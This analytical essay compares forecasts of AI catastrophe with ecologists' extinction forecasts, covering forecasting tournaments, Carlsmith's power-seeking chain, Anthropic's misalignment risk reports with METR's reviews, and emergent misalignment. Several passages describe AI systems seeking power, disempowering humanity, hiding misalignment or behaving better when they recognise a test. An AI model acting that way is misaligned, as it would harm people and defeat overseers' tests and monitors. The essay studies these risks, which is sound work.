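| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' often-quoted 12% probability of AI catastrophe is the median of only 30 people's estimates. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers, so the group may have started out more worried than other AI researchers.

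The experts' figure for catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters'. The groups differed less on whether a catastrophe would end in extinction. Going by the medians, the experts expected this in about one catastrophe in four, and the superforecasters in about one in six. They therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all.

Participants with low estimates argued that people would not hand critical systems to AI, or that regulation would work. They also thought that killing the millions of people who live in remote places would be extremely hard. Those with high estimates replied that AI would get control because it was more efficient, that it could cause mass death in many ways, and that it might need to succeed only once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after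 four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's mind.

Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they used reciprocal scoring for questions that ran past 2030. This method rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast. The fifth of participants who did best at this gave lower risks, with a median for extinction by 2100 of 0.09% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts.

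This could mean that better forecasters are less worried, since Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. But the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts, which may only show that they are a small group who often talk. If everyone in a group like this makes the same mistake, that mistake raises their reciprocal scores.

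### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier ones had happened.

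| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
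| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Critics can see exactly where they disagree with him. Someone who gives step 3 a probability of 80% can double the final figure while accepting the rest of the argument.

The result is sensitive to small changes if they all go the same way. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps and raising the last to 100% increases the overall probability from 5% to 13%. Taking ten points off all six lowers it to 1.6%. Hardly anyone could say whether step 4 should be 55% or 65%, but someone slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith at every step will estimate about eight times the risk that someone slightly more optimistic does. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

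Forecasters also easily forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived three stages has shown he is stronger than he looked. With 50% for the first stage and 80% for each of the others, the answer would have been 16%.

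Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. It leaves out other risks, such as a terrorist using AI to design a disease, so even if all six numbers were right, the total risk from AI would be higher than the chain's result.

Experts can disagree greatly even about a much shorter chain. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures would then fail to contain it, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

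Filling in a chain with the medians from a survey creates a different problem, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of people's overall estimates. Suppose three people put the chance that superintelligent AI will be built at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 20% and 50%, respectively. Their overall estimates are 0.9%, 10% and 5%, with a median of 5%, but multiplying the two medians, 50% and 20%, gives 10%.

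Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection:

- Scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

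Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the calculation again multiplies the probabilities that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in these layers. But for the risk to be below 1%, each layer would need only about a 68% chance of working. Sceptics may find that reasonable, although it has to hold for the last layer even after the first three have failed.

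Their answer would not be comparable with Carlsmith's anyway, because they consider the next few thousand years and include futures in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

### Developers' own judgements

Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own AI systems. They assess the danger from current models under current safeguards, a much narrower question than the surveys address. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

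In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By August 2026, the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the position as of July, rests on eight claims. The most important are that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed, that the misbehaviour researchers know about does little damage, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic also argues that monitoring and security would probably stop much of the harm if these claims were wrong.

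The company supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its test results. Based on each line alone, it rates the problem as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". As with repeated safety tests, the four lines add up to strong evidence only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 50%, and each finding is three times as likely with a safe model as with a misaligned one. Four independent findings lower the chance to about 1%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the model does not behave better when it recognises a test, they count as one finding and the chance falls only to 25%. The company lists models' awareness of tests among the limitations of its assessment.

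Nobody can score an estimate of "low" because it isn't a number. One reader may take it to mean 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 50. A risk that is low for today's models can also add up as new ones are released. If each half-year's new models carried a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk over 24 years would be 21%.

METR, the evaluation organisation that criticised the report for not showing that its tests would find a problem, reviewed the whole misalignment argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their main reason for thinking the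 risk low will no longer hold once the models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the report's reasoning more than its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and they say they changed no conclusions at the company's request.

METR had wider access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It adds that those models may plausibly have already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

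### Comparing the methods

Beard and colleagues rated the methods that researchers use to estimate the probability of catastrophes of all kinds. They rated each method on how well it uses the available evidence, how well it deals with uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are for policy. The methods include two that engineers use to study accidents. A fault tree traces a failure back through all the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network is similar but can also represent how one failure makes others more likely.

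| Method | Use of evidence | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Average of many opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Simple model, such as a short chain of steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

Most published AI estimates use methods from the first three rows, none of which is rated above "low" for handling uncertainty. These ratings are informal judgements that nobody has tested against outcomes. The more demanding methods would not necessarily do better with AI, because someone would still have to make up most of the numbers that go into the network.

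Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured expert elicitation. They also discuss giving more weight to experts with a good forecasting record, which works well in other fields. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, but Beard and colleagues suggest that success at predicting short-term AI milestones might help show who is right about the long term. Researchers could later test that idea with data from the tournament.

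### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute scored the forecasts and published the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the actual outcome.

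| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. But the results were not independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong on all four, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

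The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Both groups overestimated how cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity would be in 2024 and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in their own field, which happened in AI but not in climate technology.

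Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters typically did no better than two mechanical rules, assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, as it did on the Great Barrier Reef, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. An AI catastrophe would be a sharp break with the trend, so success on such questions is little evidence of anyone's ability to foresee one.

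The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. People who had predicted the near future well were about as worried about extinction as people who had predicted it badly.

This is a weak test. With only 38 questions, luck can affect the scores a lot, which makes any real relationship look smaller, and only some of the questions were about AI. But the result does mean that neither side can claim to have the better forecasters, and it doesn't support weighting opinions on extinction by short-term accuracy.

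### What faster progress implies for the risk

AI progress has continued to outpace most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with outcomes over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

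Some of those leaders, such as Amodei, also give high probabilities of disaster. Their success in predicting how fast their own companies' products would improve is little reason to trust those probabilities. They can observe that progress from inside, but they have no comparable evidence about whether the products will one day kill people.

Someone who underestimated AI progress should probably raise their estimate of the risk, and a survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much. Participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The organisers defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

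| Group | Extinction by 2100 | If AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

(The first column differs from the earlier table because it counts only those who answered the second survey.) The assumption more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate, but they remain far below the experts. Making the first step in Carlsmith's chain certain raises his total from 5% to only 8%. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and the speed of progress does little to settle that. However, these answers were for any arrival date up to 2070. An arrival around 2030 would leave less time to prepare, so it might justify a larger increase.

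Researchers have also paired people who were worried about AI with people who were not, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring each pair closer to agreement. The median pair started 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

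The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a continuing panel of experts. In September 2026 it reported that the panel put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5% for the same dates. The later figures are no higher despite four years of surprisingly fast progress, but the groups are different, and the later one may have included fewer people who specialise in AI risk.

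Nobody has validated any of these estimates of catastrophe itself, and years without a catastrophe will test them only very slowly. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 99.99% probability of no catastrophe by 2030, and its AI experts gave 99.65%, so reaching 2030 without one would barely favour either group. Even reaching 2100 without one would be only about 1.1 times as likely on the superforecasters' view as on the experts'. A catastrophe by 2100 would be stronger evidence, favouring the experts by almost six to one.

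Some forecasters are starting to use AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to find out how fast this skill declines as questions become less ordinary. The institute has started a public dashboard on which several AI models continually estimate the risk of catastrophe. Their forecasts are inexpensive and quick to update, but the models learned from human-written text, including existing arguments and figures about AI risk, so they may repeat human errors.

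## Which practices carry over to AI?

Ecologists rarely see a forecast extinction happen, so they have developed ways to check and improve their estimates without one. They test predictions of smaller declines, compare options, state what management they assume, publish their uncertainty, run more than one model and revisit old forecasts. However, they have often recommended these practices without following them. AI forecasters could adopt all six and have begun to adopt some.

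### Testing forecasts on smaller disasters

The Brook and Holmes teams each tested their models on quasi-extinction because it gave them enough events to count. Using a less severe outcome than extinction can also reveal differences that an extinction probability does not show. *A comparison of population viability measures* (Trouillier, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) simulated 4,574 invented mammal species on three maps each. In 94% of the 13,722 cases, the estimated probability of extinction within a century was exactly 0 or 100%, although two populations that both score 0 may be in very different condition.

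The equivalent for AI would be a scale of incidents of increasing severity, with catastrophe at the top. Some of the parts exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) cites a California law that makes developers assess risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which would make a good upper-middle level. Databases such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker collect reports of smaller harms. But the 2022 tournament's questions about AI disasters covered only the death of a tenth of humanity and near-extinction, which are too rare to score forecasts against.

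Reliable counts of AI incidents are also missing. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who warned that incident reports are selective, that sources give conflicting accounts of the damage, and that it is often hard to tell how much AI contributed.

In a hypothetical example, a panel considers 20 industries in each of three years, which makes 60 cases. For each case, it estimates the probability that AI will cause an incident of at least a certain severity. The organisers decide in advance which database to use and what counts as "caused by AI". After three years, they count the outcomes, as Brook and colleagues did with populations.

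| Severity of incident | Average stated probability | Cases expected | Cases that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1 million lost | 50% | 30 | 32 |
| At least $10 million lost | 20% | 12 | 11 |
| At least $100 million lost | 5% | 3 | 4 |
| At least $1 billion lost or 50 people killed | 1% | 0.6 | 1 |
| A tenth of humanity killed | 0.01% | 0.006 | 0 |

The panel's totals are close to the outcomes. Suppose it also gave 20 of the cases a 45% chance of a $10 million loss and the other 40 a 7.5% chance, and that eight of the first group and three of the second had such losses. The panel would then have shown discrimination as well as calibration. An insurer could reasonably use its estimates to set prices, and a regulator could use them to decide which industries to inspect.

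The evidence becomes weaker higher up the ladder. Four incidents in 60 cases are compatible with a probability from about 2% to 16%, and one incident in 60 is compatible with a probability from 0.04% to 9%. For the top rung, 60 cases without a catastrophe are compatible with a probability of up to about 5% per case, almost 500 times the panel's estimate. These ranges are too narrow if the cases are not independent, for example because one flaw in a popular AI system can cause losses in ten industries at once.

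More cases would not solve the main problem, which is that a catastrophe may have different causes from smaller incidents. Fraud and software faults could produce all the smaller incidents, which people can usually contain, while a catastrophe might require an AI system that resists containment. Holmes and colleagues' random-walk model predicted the overall frequency of 95% population declines well, but it estimated almost no chance of extinction for most of the populations that died out.

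Trouillier and colleagues looked for formulas to convert one measure of a population's prospects into another and found none that worked in general. Populations with the same average size could have different extinction probabilities, depending on the habitat and how far the animals moved. Similarly, forecasters can't convert a well-tested probability of a $1 billion loss from AI into a probability of human extinction.

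Forecasters can at least say in advance how a smaller AI incident would change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. For example, they can estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if an incident causing $1 billion in damage happened by 2030. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% and the chance of such an incident at 10%. If the incident would raise her estimate to 6.5%, then her estimate must fall to 1.5% if it doesn't happen, because 10% of 6.5% plus 90% of 1.5% is 2%. Writing these numbers down beforehand stops her from deciding later that either outcome confirms her view.

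The Forecasting Research Institute expected even one of its best questions of this kind to close only a small part of the gap between worried and unworried forecasters, so an incident ladder would probably not settle their dispute. The 6.5% is also a judgement, and observing the incident would not show whether it is right.

### Comparing safety measures

Ecologists' models often compare two actions better than they estimate the risk itself. An AI forecaster could likewise ask which of two safety measures would reduce a risk more, and some new models make this possible for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by states. For each kind they multiplied four quantities to get the expected yearly loss:

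- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

In an invented example, 100 gangs each make five attempts a year, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Each success does $200,000 of damage, so the expected losses are $10 million a year. If AI lets each gang make eight attempts a year with a 15% chance of success, the losses rise to $24 million. A defence that brings the chance of success back to 10% then saves $8 million a year, and one that cuts the damage per success by a quarter saves $6 million. If there are really 1,000 gangs, all these estimates are ten times too low, but the first defence still saves more.

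Murray and colleagues also broke down the probability of a successful attack by step. AI seemed to help attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, although the pattern varied between the nine models. Defenders could use such results to decide where to look first, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Comparisons of measures against catastrophe are less reliable. Suppose a panel puts the risk from people misusing AI at 1.5% and the risk from AI escaping control at 0.5%. Also suppose that screening users' requests would halve the first risk, and better tests of AI systems' behaviour would halve the second. Screening would then reduce risk by 0.75 percentage points and testing by 0.25. Screening would still reduce risk more if both risks were ten times smaller, but testing would reduce it more if the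 panel had the two estimates reversed. A government deciding whether screening is worth its cost also needs to know the absolute risk.

*Implications of different population model structures for management of threatened plants* reports that different kinds of model agreed about the dominant threats, but less about smaller effects and about scenarios far from the baseline. This is a reason for caution about unfamiliar conditions, and AI systems much more capable than today's would be very far from any baseline.

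The choice of outcome can matter too. Trouillier and colleagues found that most measures of population viability ranked populations similarly, but the rankings were more likely to differ the less alike the populations were. A safeguard that prevents much AI-aided fraud may do nothing to prevent extinction, so forecasters should compare safeguards on several outcomes of different severity.

### Stating the policy behind a forecast

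Each vaquita forecast was tied to a particular cut in drownings. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate the probability of catastrophe under each of several named policies. Existing conditional forecasts more often concern technology, such as the tournament participants' estimates of the probability of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070.

The cyberattack models do include some explicit assumptions about human behaviour. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can fully use an AI system's dangerous abilities, because they have either bypassed its safeguards or modified a freely available system. Their estimates therefore describe what happens if safeguards fail. Jackson and colleagues add that most current models assume fixed defences, whereas real defenders respond to attacks.

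Suppose a panel puts the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 4% if present rules continue and 1% if governments agree to license advanced AI. If the panel thinks licensing has a 20% chance, its overall estimate is 3.4%. A reader who accepts both risk estimates but gives licensing a 60% chance can calculate an overall risk of 2.2%.

The wording of the question needs care, however. When Robinson and colleagues reduced drownings in their simulation, everything else stayed the same. A forecaster asked about a world with licensing may reason that governments would agree to it only after a frightening accident. AI would be more dangerous in that world, so she could give it a higher estimate than a world without licensing, even if she thinks licensing reduces the risk.

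To learn what a policy would achieve, organisers should ask forecasters to imagine that governments adopt it in today's circumstances. The answers are more useful for choosing a policy than ordinary conditional forecasts, but harder to score, because governments do not adopt policies at random.

### Publishing inputs and uncertainty

Ecologists have written many standards for reporting a PVA. COSEWIC (2010), the committee that assesses endangered wildlife in Canada, asks for the data, the type of model, the starting population, the extinction threshold, the time span and the number of simulation runs. It also asks for a graph of the probability of quasi-extinction by each future year, with confidence intervals if possible, and a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes with the inputs.

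*A Protocol for Better Design, Application, and Communication of Population Viability Analyses* (Pe'er, Matsinos and colleagues, 2013) recommends that researchers report the baseline result first, then the sensitivity and uncertainty, and then the ranking of management options. It also recommends giving several measures of risk for every scenario, including the probability of extinction by year 100 where possible, so that readers can compare studies.

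Pe'er and colleagues wrote the protocol after reviewing 78 published PVAs. Researchers had rarely justified their choice of model and had often left out the baseline scenario. Many had not examined how population catastrophes affected the result, although catastrophes had strong effects in the studies that included them. The reports were so inconsistent that Pe'er and colleagues could not combine the results statistically. The PVAs had these problems even though nine earlier guides contained 318 recommendations.

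In a later audit, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Population Viability Analysis (PVA)*, Morrison and colleagues (2016) tried to rerun 90 analyses from 2000 to 2012, nearly all made with Vortex. They succeeded with 45. Another 36 failed, mostly because the reports left out essential inputs, and nine had no baseline model to rerun. The table shows some of the inputs that Vortex requires and how many of the 90 studies omitted each.

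| Required input | Studies that left it out |
|---|---|
| Yearly variation in the share of females that breed | 19 |
| Yearly variation in death rates | 17 |
| How far a few males monopolise mating | 10 |
| Average death rates | 8 |
| Number of animals the habitat can support | 7 |
| Starting population | 2 |

The two most common omissions concern the variation between good and bad years, which is needed to calculate the probability of extinction. Studies in prestigious journals did no better than others. All 45 analyses that ran gave results consistent with the originals, so the main problem was missing information rather than faulty arithmetic. However, Morrison and colleagues adjusted their guesses about unclear inputs when the results at first disagreed, which made a match more likely. Other people can find out why a repeatable analysis is wrong, though being repeatable doesn't make it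 right.

Reporting does not seem to have improved much over time. Morrison and colleagues found no link between a study's year and whether they could repeat it. Lawson and colleagues (2020) report in *Decision context as an essential component of population viability analysis* that Chaudhary and Oli graded 160 PVAs from 1990 to 2017 on whether they contained essential parts, and found that quality had declined.

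Lawson and colleagues object that this grading ignored usefulness, because a model with gaps may still be the best available guide to an urgent decision. This is a good defence of working with poor data, but it doesn't excuse failing to describe the data, and Lawson and colleagues agree that researchers should report their methods and assumptions clearly.

Published figures for AI catastrophe are often a single percentage with no interval. The cyberattack models are far more detailed, and the detail also shows how much judgement went into them. For a baseline without AI, Murray and colleagues used figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, which are patchy because attackers seldom publicise failures and victims often keep attacks quiet. One expert reviewed each model.

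To estimate what AI adds, the researchers linked each input to AI systems' scores on two sets of hacking tasks. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The experts followed the IDEA procedure, which the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also recommends for other AI risks.

The model of ransomware attacks on small firms had ten uncertain inputs and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. This took so long that the experts covered only that model. For the other eight models, the researchers had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

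Because Murray and colleagues published intermediate results, readers can see where a surprising answer came from. In two of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 appeared to reduce expected losses, partly because Claude thought such tools would hinder skilled attackers. But some of the apparent reduction came from the method. Claude had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where it expected little change.

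A sensitivity analysis should change several inputs together. Pe'er and colleagues found that ecologists rarely did this. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an AI system is equally likely to be skilled, completing each step 90% of the time, or unskilled, completing each step 10% of the time. Each step then has an average success rate of 50%, so treating the steps as independent gives a 6% chance of completing all four. The true chance is 33%, because a system that is good at one step is probably good at the others.

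Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence. Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking experts about each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. They also take all the inputs for each simulation run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's answers stay together. Survey organisers lose this connection between one person's answers when they multiply the medians of separate questions.

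*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that covers more kinds of harm. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how failures in a nuclear plant could combine to cause an accident. In the AI version, assessors work through a system's abilities and possible uses, trace how each could lead to harm, and place each risk in a band instead of giving a single number. They also record their assumptions and uncertainty in a workbook. The inputs are still mostly judgements, because there is no long record of failures. But a band with stated limits, unlike a rating of "low", can be compared with later events.

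### Using independent models and panels

Pe'er and colleagues describe planning for the northern spotted owl as a rare case where researchers used several kinds of population viability analysis to rank plans for a large area. Comparing models can expose their assumptions, but only if the models really differ. The five programs that Brook and colleagues tested gave similar results partly because they all used the same data.

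Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement that AI risk also needs several models. They suggest that two models could disagree about the yearly damage and still agree on which of three safety measures would work best. Weather forecasters average their models, giving more weight to those with better records. Nobody can weight models this way for AI catastrophe, because no model has a record of predicting one.

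Murray and colleagues compared estimates from the nine human experts and Claude's five imaginary ones on ransomware attacks on small firms. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if one panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of the other's, its estimate of the total loss is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the total risk that AI adds were in some cases more than ten times higher than Claude's.

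The comparison shows that replacing the human panel could change the answer greatly, though it doesn't show which panel was closer to the truth. Claude's five characters also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five answers came from one AI model. Jackson and colleagues warn of a further circularity in using AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI.

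Organisers of catastrophe forecasts could recruit panels from different professions and record their answers before the panels have any contact. The tournament brought AI experts and superforecasters together, which let them exchange arguments but made their final answers less independent. Even separate panels may not be fully independent, since their members may have read the same few writers on AI risk.

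Independent models can also share omissions. Each covers only the dangers its makers thought of, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods therefore produce minimum estimates of the total risk. If ten models all leave out the same danger, their estimates may agree closely and all be too low.

### Checking old forecasts on a schedule

Pe'er and colleagues recommend that ecologists keep testing a population viability analysis as new counts arrive, though few do. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute has scored the tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. Forecasters still need to publish, with each forecast, when someone will score it and by what rules.

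Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally thought that a risk model should be updated after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, and not only on scheduled dates. This makes sense for updating, but scoring needs fixed dates. Otherwise a forecaster can wait for a good moment to be scored, or replace a failing forecast before anyone has counted its errors. An organiser can revise the current estimate whenever the evidence changes and still score the original one every December.

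Researchers can check some parts of a model without waiting for a disaster. Jackson and colleagues suggest randomised trials in which some novices get AI help with a hacking task and others do not. Researchers could then compare the difference between the groups with the experts' estimate in the model. A match would support that estimate, but it would not show that the estimates for other steps of the attack are right.

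Researchers could also run a larger test of the cyberattack models. Murray and colleagues made a conditional forecast of the losses if AI systems could reliably complete all the tasks in both benchmarks. Once AI systems reach that level, researchers can compare the predicted losses with recorded ones.

A mismatch between forecast and outcome will be hard to interpret, because defences will have changed and ransom payments vary widely from year to year. Few attackers will be working without AI by then, so researchers will also lack a comparison group. They can still rerun the model with the observed numbers of attackers and attempts, as Ferrer and colleagues did with the vultures' birth and death rates, to see which inputs were wrong. This requires the original inputs, which Morrison and colleagues could not fully recover for half of the PVAs they tried to repeat.

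## Which errors recur, and where does the comparison fail?

Careful reporting doesn't prevent every bad forecast, because a clearly reported assumption can still be wrong. Several mistakes that ecologists have made repeatedly now appear in estimates of the risk from AI. AI also raises problems that ecologists do not face, and some critics conclude that governments should ignore probabilities of AI catastrophe.

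### Assuming that the future will resemble the record

The plant forecasts that Crone and colleagues checked tended to be worse where the environment had changed more. Estimates of catastrophe can go wrong in the same way when someone extends a pattern beyond the conditions that produced it. titotal gives an example from terrorism. Researchers studied more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that deadlier attacks were steadily rarer. Extending that trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of human extinction by terrorism within 50 years.

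titotal warns readers not to take this number seriously. The trend held for death tolls spanning a factor of about a thousand, but the extrapolation goes ten million times further. If the slope of the line (on logarithmic scales) is wrong by 1, the answer is wrong by a factor of ten million, and the slope had varied by more than that during the 50 years.

Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI in a similar way would probably also give a tiny risk, but that estimate would describe today's systems, and people mostly disagree about systems that do not exist yet. Forecasters who extend the recent pace of AI progress for decades also assume stationarity, because they expect the growth rate to stay the same. That assumption often works over a few years. In the 2022 tournament, the typical forecaster did no better than simple trend extrapolation.

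### Leaving out the unfamiliar event

In *Understanding and Predicting Ecological Dynamics* (2008), Doak and colleagues surveyed established field ecologists about major surprises, meaning large, unexpected changes in a species' numbers caused by a process nobody had suspected. Most had seen at least one in their careers. Sea otters in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, for example, had been recovering from the fur trade when their numbers collapsed in the 1990s. The likely cause was killer whales, which had rarely eaten otters before, so earlier counts showed no sign of the threat.

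The survey's result could arise even if most studies end without a surprise. If each five-year study had a 10% chance of one, an ecologist who ran ten studies would have a 65% chance of meeting at least one. That rate would still be serious for a long forecast, because it implies an 88% chance of a major surprise within a century. Doak and colleagues concluded that better statistics could not easily remove this uncertainty, and that managers should be cautious and ready to adapt. *Ecological surprise*, a later review, predicts that surprises will become more common as people put more pressure on ecosystems.

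AI researchers have also been surprised, for example to find that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why this effect, called emergent misalignment, spreads so widely. A risk model written before the discovery would have had no step for this effect.

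No model can calculate the probability that it has left something out. A survey like Doak's gives at least a rough estimate of that probability from outside the model. AI researchers could make a similar estimate by asking how often a system has done something important that nobody predicted.

### Convenient tests and false agreement

Brook and colleagues tested population viability analysis on unusually well-studied animals, and AI forecasters similarly tend to test themselves on questions that are easy to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 people gave a combined probability of 96%. To make the question answerable, its writers defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics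 and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results did not even show whether AI could replace workers.

Safety tests can have a similar gap. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, existing benchmarks measure how safe a model is at one point in time, not how much fine-tuning has changed it. A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly and still learn little about the versions customers later make.

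Agreement between forecasts can also mislead. The five programs Brook and colleagues compared all used the same data, whereas AI forecasts may share a starting point that is only one person's guess. In a hypothetical example from titotal, a prominent thinker suggests a 5% probability for some new danger, others start from that number, and 5% comes to look like the moderate consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the published medians of the 2022 tournament could influence later tournaments in the same way.

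Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. He scores two hypothetical experts' evidence for a coming catastrophe at 4.5% and 6%. The combined score is about 8% if their evidence is separate, but about 5% if they have merely read the same articles.

### Quoting a number without its conditions

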